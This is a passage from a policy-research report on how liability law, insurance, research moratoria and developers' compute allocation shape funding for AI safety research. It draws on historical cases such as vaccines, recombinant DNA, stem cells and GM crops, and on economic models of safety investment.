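*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied manufacturing companies and found that low and moderate liability costs increased innovation, while very high costs reduced it. At the average level in the sample, liability costs raised the share of sales spent on research by 15 percent, for example from 4 percent to 4.6 percent.

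The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But the 15 percent covers all kinds of research, so it doesn't show how much went to safety. Companies that launch many new products may attract more lawsuits, which could explain part of the link.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell when US states limited doctors' liability for malpractice. The drop was largest in fields where patients sue most often. A doctor who worries less about lawsuits has less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. Liability had apparently created demand for safer devices, much as GDPR did for privacy tools.

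Liability had the opposite effect when it fell on suppliers. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants, because the implants' maker had gone bankrupt. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used difference-in-differences to study the effect of suppliers' increased liability risk, and found a large fall in innovation in medical implants but no significant change in polymer patents. Implants were a tiny market for the suppliers, who could stop selling to implant makers and lose little revenue. A cloud company that feared lawsuits over AI could similarly turn away a small safety start-up that needed to run dangerous models for its tests.

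Lawsuits also seem to affect sales more than research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo followed leading medical device companies and found that defendants, and other companies selling the same category of device, introduced fewer new products but didn't slow their patenting. An AI developer might likewise delay releasing a model after a lawsuit but continue training the next one, in which case capabilities spending would hardly change.

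### Why vaccine makers left

Very high liability can drive companies out of a market, as it did with the DTP vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). People filed only nine product liability suits against the vaccine's makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was more than 200 times its annual sales. That estimate reflects what people might win in court, which could be far more than the harm the vaccine did.

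*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1986 only one company still made the polio vaccine and only one made the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. It attributes the other companies' exits to rising production costs and a small market as well as lawsuits. Vaccines protect many people who never receive them, so society lost much more from these exits than the companies did.

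Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme that pays injured people from a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove that the maker did anything wrong. In return, makers are no longer liable for unavoidable side effects if the vaccine was properly made and came with proper warnings. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz* that the law also blocks lawsuits claiming that a different design would have been safer.

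From 1988 to 1992 the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP vaccine and $0.06 on a dose that protected only against diphtheria and tetanus. A company that developed a safer DTP vaccine would presumably have paid the same tax as its rivals, so the tax gave companies little reason to develop one. The law instead relied on federal agencies to promote better designs.

### What brought investment back?

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, found that clinical trials of new vaccines increased 2.5-fold after three policies, including the 1986 scheme. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to cover flu shots in full.

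Finkelstein compared vaccines for the diseases these policies affected with vaccines for 26 other diseases. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each affected disease, which had averaged 0.5 a year before. They had no clear effect on patents or animal tests, so companies may mostly have been developing ideas they already had.

The liability scheme seems to have had uneven effects on vaccine trials. Between 1983–1986 and 1996–1999, the average number of trials per year rose from 0.5 to 2.25 for pertussis and from 0.25 to 2.75 for diphtheria and tetanus. It hardly changed for polio and measles, whose vaccines the scheme also covered. The two increases overlap because Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease.

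Kim and colleagues separated the effects of the liability scheme from those of Medicare's coverage of hepatitis B and flu vaccines, using data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. Both policies increased production, but the effect of Medicare coverage was up to six times as large. Medicare coverage also led companies to develop more new vaccines overall, while the liability scheme did so only in markets with a single company.

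Protecting AI developers from lawsuits could similarly keep them in business without giving them a reason to fund safety research. The vaccine evidence suggests they would be more likely to fund it if somebody paid more for safer models.

### Who pays for safety in a chain of companies?

When an AI product causes harm, the company that trained the underlying model and the company that built the product may both be responsible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing clients, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions.

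The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates a fee with each client, the clients add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. An accident, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, costs the client money through fines or a damaged reputation. For each unit a client sells, its production and accident costs together are

a + b / (k + n^r)^z.

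Here k is the amount of safety data the client collects and n is the amount the provider collects. The exponent r is between 0 and 1 and measures how useful the provider's data are for the client's task. Better training can reduce the accident costs in b but not those in a, and z determines how quickly more data reduce costs.

Each client has a target level of safety and does whatever work the provider has left undone. Clients therefore cut back when the provider does more, and total safety rises only once the provider's work alone exceeds their target. Clients generally aim for more safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit, because a client with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals. But competition also reduces profits, so more intense competition can lower safety spending.

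The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Suppose another $12 million of safety training would save ten clients $2 million each. The industry would gain $8 million. But if the provider can get only half the savings in higher fees, it receives $10 million and loses $2 million on the training. The clients would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided how much to spend.

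The size of the shortfall depends on the provider's share of the gains, s. If clients pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, the provider collects the following fraction of the data that would be best for the industry:

s^(1/(1 − r)).

If s and r are both one half, this is only a quarter. Suppose there are ten clients and each unit of data costs $1 million, whoever collects it. The provider then collects 6.25 units instead of the ideal 25. Its contribution to each client's safety falls from 5 units to 2.5, and each client collects another 2.5 to make up the difference. The final products are equally safe, but the industry spends about $6 million more on safety than necessary. Higher safety spending can therefore reflect duplicated work.

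Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't necessarily improve safety. If a regulator moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and safety stays the same. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly lowers profits and may reduce safety spending.

### When minimum standards help and when they backfire

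A minimum standard never reduces safety in Tsoy's model. A standard for clients has no effect if it is below their own safety target and increases safety if it is above it. A standard for the provider makes it do more safety work, although the clients may then do less.

A strict standard can still drive the provider out. Suppose the AI is worth $80 million a year to the clients and the provider receives half of that in fees. The provider will leave if its annual costs, including the cost of meeting the standard, exceed $40 million. If they were $60 million, it would leave even though the provider and clients together would be $20 million a year better off with the AI. A very strict standard for clients could also make them stop using the AI.

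Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only ordinary accidents that become rarer with more training. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm outsiders whom clients have little reason to protect.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses an economic model to show how a weak standard can reduce safety. A provider builds a general AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They agree on how to share the revenue before either invests. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If a regulator sets a standard only for the specialist, the provider can neglect safety because the specialist has to meet the standard anyway.

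The table shows what their equations give if the two companies share revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety added by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak standard is slightly below the safety level the companies would have reached without it. It leads the provider to stop investing in safety and leaves the specialist with almost no profit. The fall in final safety is small here, but larger when the provider gets more of the revenue. Standards for both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because once the provider had finished its part, the specialist would gain by doing less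 than it had promised.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Tsoy's model the provider negotiates after investing, so neglecting safety lowers its fees, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model its share of the revenue is already fixed when it invests. Regulation therefore seems more likely to backfire where providers and clients sign long contracts that don't mention safety.

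### AI liability law in 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

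Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal law for harm from defective AI systems. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if they publish technical information about their models.

AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and by 137 percent in 2025 alone, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user. The parties later settled.

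Most AI lawsuits so far have been about issues like copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders. A developer that fears a copyright suit may spend more on lawyers and licenses, but that spending doesn't prevent dangerous accidents. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how strongly liability encourages safety research.

### Do insurers pay for safety?

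Compulsory insurance could reduce the judgment-proof problem. If the $400 million company in the first example had to insure itself against the full $1 billion, its insurer would have a reason to charge it less for spending more on safety. This works only if the insurer can tell how safe the company's model is.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. S&P Global also names AIG and Great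 American among the insurers that have asked regulators to let them limit AI claims.

These exclusions are optional. In July, Insurance Journal quoted a lawyer who expected insurers to adopt them rapidly, but Verisk didn't yet know how many had done so. Other policies may still cover some losses. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says cyber or property insurance might cover an AI failure that disrupts a supply chain.

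An insurance exclusion can increase the demand for safety. A hospital that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself has more reason to choose a safe one, as the clients in Tsoy's model do. But a small company may be unable to pay without insurance. Its victims would then receive little, and it would have less reason to be careful.

Several insurers, including CFC, are explicitly adding AI coverage to technology, professional and cyber policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A start-up called AIUC goes further by testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and basing the price and availability of insurance on the results (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models (Fortune, 2025).

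At least one insurance company therefore does some safety testing, though its customers presumably bear the cost. There seems to be no public figure for how much insurers spend on such tests. Testing a business's AI agent against an existing standard is closer to compliance spending than to safety research. There is little sign that insurers fund research on new safety methods. An insurer that did would share the benefit with its rivals, whose claims would fall too.

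Private insurers would struggle to cover a failure that harmed thousands of customers at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses. The backstop would be modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. CSIS also wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI systems.

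Those checks would be crucial if the backstop also capped developers' liability, because a cap reduces safety spending in the same way as being unable to pay. In the first example, capping a rich company's liability at $400 million would cut its safety spending from $20 million to $10 million. The independent checks would have to be strict enough to make the company spend the other $10 million.

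## What happened to research money under past moratoria?

A company that faces liability can continue an activity if it is willing to pay for the harm it causes. A moratorium removes that choice with a ban, meant to be temporary, on the activity or its funding. Since the 1970s, governments and scientists have halted several kinds of research for periods ranging from months to years. Some halts stopped the work itself, while others cut off only one source of money.

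### A moratorium that scientists chose

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one species and joining it to DNA from another. Some feared that a harmless bacterium could acquire dangerous genes and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used genes from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but scientists observed it universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

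About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, in California, and voted to resume most of the work under safety rules. The moratorium had lasted seven months. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a serious drawback it had for safety research: scientists needed the experiments they considered too dangerous in order to find out how dangerous the technique was. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later in 1975.

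Nobody seems to have published a figure for spending on recombinant DNA research before and after the moratorium. Most of the money was federal. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* lists NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture as the main federal funders. These agencies had little reason to withdraw funding, since the moratorium covered only some experiments and was much shorter than most research grants.

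The rules that replaced the moratorium had a longer effect. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to one where scientists work through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Few laboratories met the highest standards, so some researchers had to wait or build one that did. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a chronology written for Congress, dates the first relaxation of the rules to December 1978. In July 1981 NIH exempted research with a common laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies. NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

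In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the moratorium and the rules together set the field back by two or three years at most. This is his judgment, informed by serving on the NIH committee that oversaw the rules.

NIH didn't propose a program of experiments to assess the risks of recombinant DNA until April 1979, more than four years after Asilomar. By then, a workshop of experts had already agreed, in June 1977, that the common laboratory strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA couldn't make it cause disease. Before NIH's proposal, much of the effort went into compliance. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of the NIH director's time from 1976 to 1978.

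Private money arrived while the restrictions were in place. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, started in 1976, when the rules were strictest. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the research, some of which would have extended the rules to companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. When Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, the price more than doubled on the first day. Investors seem to have expected the restrictions to ease and the market to be large. They had less reason to wait than the investors in Bernanke's model, who couldn't tell how long the bad news would last.

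A little of the work moved elsewhere. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about six months. In 1978 a Harvard team took an experiment with the human insulin gene to a British government laboratory, because American rules required a level of containment that the team couldn't get in the United States.

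### When one funder stops paying

The US limits on stem-cell research restricted federal money but did not stop the research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. Federal law barred funding for research that destroyed embryos, so the biotechnology company Geron paid for the work when James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998. NIH invited grant proposals in 2000, but the new Bush administration put them on hold. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal money to research on cell lines (self-renewing supplies of cells) that already existed. Companies, donors and states could still fund any stem-cell research.

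To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American laboratories had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the new policy affected only stem cells. The economists then estimated how far American stem-cell research fell behind foreign research, after allowing for the trend in RNA interference.

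American output was 51 percent lower than expected in 2001, 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. As with the GDPR estimates, these are relative falls, so Americans may not have published fewer stem-cell papers than before.

The fall in 2001 can't have much to do with the August announcement. A project in this field takes about six months to a year to produce a paper, so most papers from 2001 came from work that began before the announcement. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers before anyone knew what the policy would be. That fits the theory that people react to signals, but it makes it hard to separate the effect of the limits from the effect of expecting them.

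The result also depends on the comparison group. When the economists used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, they found a significant fall only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because a scientist who lost access to embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal cells.

Rich universities recovered best. The average fall was about 33 percent at the top 25 American universities and 46 percent at other American institutions, and the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, awarded nearly $1.8 million in grants in 2005 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who used both federal and private money had to keep two physically separate laboratories, which Harvard could afford more easily than most. State money came too late to explain the start of the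 recovery, since the first state to pay out grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

Working with foreign partners also let some of the research move abroad without the researchers having to leave. The number of papers Americans wrote with scientists abroad fell in 2001 but was unaffected after that, while the number written by Americans alone fell further.

Federal funding grew even under the limits, from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008. Private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement, but donors needed about three years to organize the replacement money, even though the field had famous universities and the hope of curing diabetes. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

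The dispute was about embryos, so the policy had no exemption for safety research. Scientists studying whether transplanted cells would form tumors needed the same cells as other researchers. Most of the approved lines had also been in contact with mouse cells, so they were poorly suited to treating patients. The policy thus denied federal money to newer lines that could have been safer.

### An exemption for work that protects the public

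In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to the Department of Health and Human Services statement, the pause applied to projects that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause in December 2017.

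The pause affected few projects. According to HHS, NIH first identified 18 and asked the scientists leading them to assess whether the pause applied to their work. Discover later reported that 21 projects lost funding. Most of the money had come from the federal government, and companies had little reason to replace it because the research offered no obvious product to sell.

The moratorium covered safety-motivated work from the start. Supporters of this research say it helps to identify dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics think it could start a pandemic. The government couldn't exempt all safety research, because the two sides disagreed about which projects made people safer. Instead, it let the head of a funding agency allow work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Tests of naturally occurring viruses could also continue, unless scientists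 expected them to make a virus more dangerous.

By December 2017 NIH had made exceptions for ten of the 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then its director. Each project needed its own decision. Five of the ten concerned MERS, and scientists needed some of that work to develop animals for testing treatments. *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reported that officials still hadn't decided on a handful of studies on the day the pause ended. Three years is most of the life of a typical grant, so a project that waited that long may have lost its staff.

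The pause also led to some safety research. The government paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about $1 million to assess the risks and benefits of the experiments, and used the results in writing its new rules. Under those rules, reviewers examine the riskiest proposals before NIH funds them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the change, though some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. Funding became available again, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to it for dangerous gain-of-function research.

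### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European moratorium on new genetically modified (GM) crops began in October 1998, when the EU stopped approving them, though no law required it to. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The EU approved its next GM crop, a sweet corn for import, in May 2004.

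The moratorium covered only commercial approvals, so companies could still apply to run field trials. But the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported in 2003 that applications had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. In its survey, about three fifths of the private companies had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. The main reasons organizations gave were unclear law and an uncertain market. Companies might exaggerate in such a survey, but the number of applications, which comes from official records, also fell.

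The moratorium wasn't the only cause. European supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products at about the same time, and protesters destroyed some of the trials. Companies might have given up on Europe even if governments had kept approving crops. Either way, they had little reason to fund research, even where it was allowed, once they no longer expected to sell the results.

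Public money for research on the safety of GM organisms rose from roughly €4 million a year to €20 million, before allowing for inflation. CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects* counts 81 such projects between 1985 and 2000, with about €70 million from the EU. The European Commission (2010) counts 50 that began between 2001 and 2010, with €200 million.

The two counts aren't quite comparable. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* describes the later 50 as selected projects, and some of them covered other aspects of genetic modification. The periods also don't match the moratorium, which began during the first and ended during the second. Still, differences in counting alone can't easily explain an increase this large.

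National governments paid for safety research as well. Britain spent about £6 million on large field trials that compared wildlife in GM and conventional crops, while the industry agreed not to grow the GM crops commercially. Most of the results appeared in 2003, and both sides could use them. Weeds and insects were scarcer in GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional crops, but more plentiful in GM corn.

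This public spending didn't replace what companies had withdrawn. Monsanto alone spent around $500 million a year on research worldwide in the early 2000s, 25 times the EU's annual spending on GM safety. Because the public money went to safety research, safety's share of European GM research almost certainly rose while the total fell. Some of the lost company research was also safety research, since companies use field trials to collect the evidence that regulators require.

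Most of the private money for GM crop research never returned to Europe after the moratorium. Syngenta moved much of its crop biotechnology research from Britain to the United States in 2004, the year the moratorium ended. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe. Regulators had still very rarely approved new crops for cultivation, and this evidently mattered more to companies than the formal end of the moratorium.

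### Nuclear power after a decision to leave

A nuclear phase-out shows what can happen to safety research when an industry has no future in a country. It is an extreme case and not strictly a moratorium, because it is meant to be permanent.

According to the International Energy Agency, nuclear power's share of its member governments' spending on energy research fell from about three quarters in the mid-1970s to about a fifth by the late 2010s. Phase-outs explain only part of this decline. Governments greatly increased research on renewable energy and efficiency, which would have reduced the nuclear share anyway, and many members never decided to give up nuclear power. The agency's figures also leave out most company spending.

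The German government agreed with power companies in 2000 to close the country's nuclear reactors, and put the agreement into law in 2002. It extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three closed in April 2023. Siemens, which had built the country's reactors, merged its reactor business into a French-led company in 2001 and left the nuclear industry altogether in 2011.

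The German government kept spending tens of millions of euros a year on research into reactor safety and waste disposal throughout the phase-out, even after the last reactor had closed. It did so because the reactors ran for two decades after the phase-out law, they have to be dismantled and their waste stored, and several neighboring countries still run reactors close to the border.

Money alone wasn't enough to keep the work going, however. Students had less reason to study nuclear engineering in a country that was closing its reactors. In 2000 German research centers formed an alliance to maintain expertise because they expected a shortage of specialists. A government can fund a safety program for a declining industry, but it may also have to train the specialists that the industry used to train.

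### Did the money come back?

The table compares the five cases. The entries on private money are the least certain because companies rarely publish what they spend on one line of research.

| Case | Private money | Public money | Safety research | Work abroad | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small at first, then grew quickly | Continued | No exemption; NIH risk program came in 1979 | A little, under the later rules | Rapid growth |
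| US stem-cell limits, 2001–09 | Roughly matched public money | Grew, but only for old cell lines | No exemption | More joint work with foreign scientists | Output largely recovered by 2007 |
| US virus research, 2014–17 | Little to begin with | New funding stopped for about 20 projects | About half of the projects exempted | Not measured | Funding reopened, then another halt in 2025 |
| GM crops in Europe, 1998–2004 | Left | Rose for safety research | Trials legal, but applications fell by about three quarters | Companies moved research to the US | Most private money stayed away |
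| German nuclear power, from 2002 | Left | Continued for safety and waste | Continued after the last reactor closed | Reactor business went to a French-led company | No return |

Private money stayed, or soon arrived, where investors could still expect to sell something. Genentech's backers could expect to sell insulin, and donors to stem-cell research could hope for a diabetes treatment. GM companies in Europe couldn't expect a market even after the moratorium ended. This suggests that investors care more about the market they expect after a moratorium than about its official length, although five cases can't prove it. The European moratorium also lasted almost ten times as long as the one on recombinant DNA, so the effects of length and market prospects are hard to separate.

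Governments rarely replaced the private money that left, but they paid for safety research when voters were worried. In Europe, the worry that stopped approvals probably also increased the safety budget, so the moratorium can't be credited with the whole increase. Safety funding can also arrive late. By the time NIH had a program to study the risks of recombinant DNA, it had already begun to relax the rules that such a program might have informed.

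Exemptions for safety research only partly worked, for different reasons. The biologists of 1974 couldn't exempt the experiments that would measure the risk, because the experiments themselves created that risk. US officials could exempt virus projects, but had to argue over each one. European companies needed no exemption for field trials, but abandoned them anyway. An exemption is therefore most likely to work if officials can tell in advance which projects qualify, and if someone outside the restricted industry has a reason to pay for them.

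In most of the cases, work moved abroad, often without anyone relocating. American stem-cell scientists found foreign co-authors, and companies closed one laboratory while expanding another. A country that counted only its own research would have recorded a fall in each case. The recombinant DNA moratorium displaced the least work, probably because scientists in every country observed it. New York's freeze on large data centers has the narrowest reach, covering a single state.

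### Who paid for safety then, and who pays now?

The most important difference between these fields and AI is the source of safety funding. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, wrote the safety rules, and funded the experiments to assess the risks. The European Commission and the German government also paid for safety research out of taxes. None of these budgets depended on the profits of the restricted industry.

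By rough totals for 2026, governments provide only 3 to 9 percent of AI safety funding. If developers cut their safety compute by a tenth, governments would have to increase their own safety spending by 70 percent under the low estimates, and more than triple it under the high ones, to make up the difference. Governments could do that, but probably not within months. Even NIH, which already had the money and the scientists, took years to set up its program on recombinant DNA.

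Frontier AI research also differs in scale. Harvard could raise $50 million for stem-cell research from a few donors, and the virus pause stopped about 20 projects, whereas frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year on research compute. To replace even a modest part of the safety compute, donors would need far more money than the stem-cell donors did, and they would also need the developers' permission to work on the best models.

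Governments also have less control over AI through funding than they had over recombinant DNA research. NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, and most companies followed them voluntarily. AI developers don't depend on government grants, so a pause on training more capable models would probably need a law and inspectors. The recombinant DNA moratorium worked without either because the scientists it restricted had asked for it.

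A pause could be easier on safety research because researchers could still study AI models that already exist, much as British ecologists could study GM crops that companies had already developed. The biologists of 1974 couldn't do this, since the organisms they worried about didn't exist yet. But safety researchers would face the same problem with questions about models more capable than today's, such as whether a method for detecting deception still works on them.

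The past cases are least informative about restricted industries that are also the main funders of their own safety research. German taxpayers could pay for reactor safety research whether or not Siemens made a profit. Much of the money for AI safety comes from AI developers or from donors whose wealth depends partly on AI companies, so a pause could leave both with less to give.

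## Where would a developer's extra safety compute come from?

A frontier developer can use its chips to serve customers, build more capable models or study how to make models safer. A rule that raises safety's share of compute therefore has to lower the share of something else. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. One percent of that is $500 million, which is more than the low estimate for total philanthropic spending on AI safety this year.

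A developer could take the extra safety compute from serving customers, who would get less service, or from capabilities research, which would delay better models. Gan built an economic model to compare these losses.

### How the model works

The model covers one developer, from the point where AI can do all of the developer's programming to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At the start, the developer allocates 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With those shares, getting from the first point to the second takes 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the shares.

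The speed of capabilities research is

q × √(x × K),

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capabilities research, and q measures how much the current AI helps with the work. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by only 29 percent at any given date and level of capability. Development then takes about 22 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If s is safety's share of compute, the developer learns at the following rate, compared with its rate at a 5 percent share:

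½ + ½ × √(s / 5%).

Half of what the developer learns about safety comes without setting compute aside, for instance from watching how its models behave in use, and this half stays fixed when safety's share of compute changes. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk per month is

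(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of running a model of the current capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable model. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slower research exposes people to each model for longer, but it also leaves more time to build up safety knowledge before the next one arrives.

A regulator chooses the shares of compute that minimize total risk, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during development, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake the developer. Within these limits, a developer that keeps 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research can cut customers' share from 45 to about 35 percent and raise safety's share from 5 to about 15 percent.

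### When should capabilities research pay?

Gan then compares ways to get slightly more safety compute than that. Taking it from capabilities research lowers the risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because the developer has learned more by the time dangerous models arrive. But each percentage point taken from capabilities research also delays the end of development by about 0.11 months. Once development ends, customers could have the compute that capabilities research was using. The developer therefore loses a lot from the delay if customers can use that compute and little if they can't, for example because it built its data centers for training.

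The table converts Gan's results into percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Source of one more point of safety compute | Fall in risk | Customer services lost | Fall in risk per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Capabilities research, if customers can later use all its compute | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Capabilities research, if customers can use none of it | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

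A developer can take extra safety compute from customers or from capabilities research. It loses the same amount either way if customers can use 63.5 percent of the compute after development ends, which is the funding threshold. Above that threshold, the developer loses less by taking the compute from customers. Otherwise, some should come from capabilities research too. If customers can never use more than their original 45 percent, the best fixed split leaves their share unchanged, cuts capabilities research to about 41 percent and gives safety about 14 percent.

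The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, losing a percentage point delays it less, and it becomes the better source of safety compute no matter how much customers can use. The same happens if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services, because each further cut hurts them more.

Gan's most important assumption is probably that the value of service to customers rises with the square root of the compute they get. If it rose in direct proportion, the threshold would fall to 36.5 percent, and the developer should take compute from customers even if they could never use the extra compute. If it rose with the fourth root, the threshold would be about 240 percent, which no customer share can reach, so the developer should always take compute from capabilities research. Estimates of how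 customers respond to prices suggest that the value levels off even faster than the fourth root, which favors taking compute from capabilities research. But Gan notes that these estimates measure only short-run responses.

### From 75 to 51 percent

In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Raising safety's share of compute to about 15 percent throughout, by taking compute from customers, lowers the chance to 58 percent. Using most of the extra compute early lowers it to 51 percent. In that case, safety's share starts at more than a third and is back to 5 percent by the halfway point. Using it early helps more because safety knowledge reduces the risk at every later stage, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

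These results depend on an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, careful regulation reduces the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. As a result, safety knowledge halves the danger of any given model about every eight months, even if safety gets only 5 percent of compute.

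If safety research is a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe is about 98 percent at full speed, and nearly tripling safety's share lowers it only to about 97 percent. The model is therefore more useful for comparing sources of compute than for predicting how much the compute will reduce the risk.

### What Anthropic told investors

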